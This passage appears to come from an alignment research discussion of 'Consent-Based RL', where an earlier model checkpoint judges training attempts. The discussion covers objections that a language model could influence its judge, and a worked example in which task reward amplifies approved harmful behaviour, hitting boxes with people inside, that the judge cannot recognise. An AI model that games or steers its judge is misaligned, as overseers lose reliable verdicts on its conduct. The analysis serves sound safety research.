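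The same commenter objected that the scheme rewards the model for looking good to the judge, though perhaps no more than existing methods do. *Consent-Based RL* considers attempts that look fine but reinforce a bad persona. It argues that language models are very good at noticing subtle details in text, especially if asked which traits an attempt would reinforce. Another commenter replied that subtle signals can also steer a judge in ways people don't intend. This commenter expected Goodhart's law to apply because a language model, unlike a delivery robot, has plenty of opportunity to influence its judge.

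The proposal also covers the case where the trained model has a concept that the judge lacks. The delivery model may learn that a box in the road has a person in it, while the original checkpoint, which acts as the judge, recognizes only a box. The author expects an aligned model that learns to hit such boxes to regard this as a compulsion it doesn't endorse, which would show up as disagreement between checkpoints. The author also suggests training the original model to predict what happens in the environment, so that it learns the same concepts. Both answers are predictions that need testing.

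Conditioning on approval alone would limit the damage from such a blind spot. Suppose the base model hits an occupied box in 1 of 10,000 attempts, and the checkpoint approves all of these and half of all attempts. Conditioning on approval raises the rate to 2 in 10,000. But the proposal also keeps the task's own reward, which removes the 1/Z limit on this increase, and its description includes no KL penalty. Even with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, if hitting the box earns one extra point for speed, the odds of hitting it rise by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. Nearly every approved attempt then hits the box.

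The later post *fake alignment till you make alignment* proposes using consent-based training only after other training has given the model a "solid basin of goodness". That order makes sense because the same checkpoint supplies both the prior and the verdicts, so a fault in its values could make bad behaviour common in the prior and also lead the judge to approve it.
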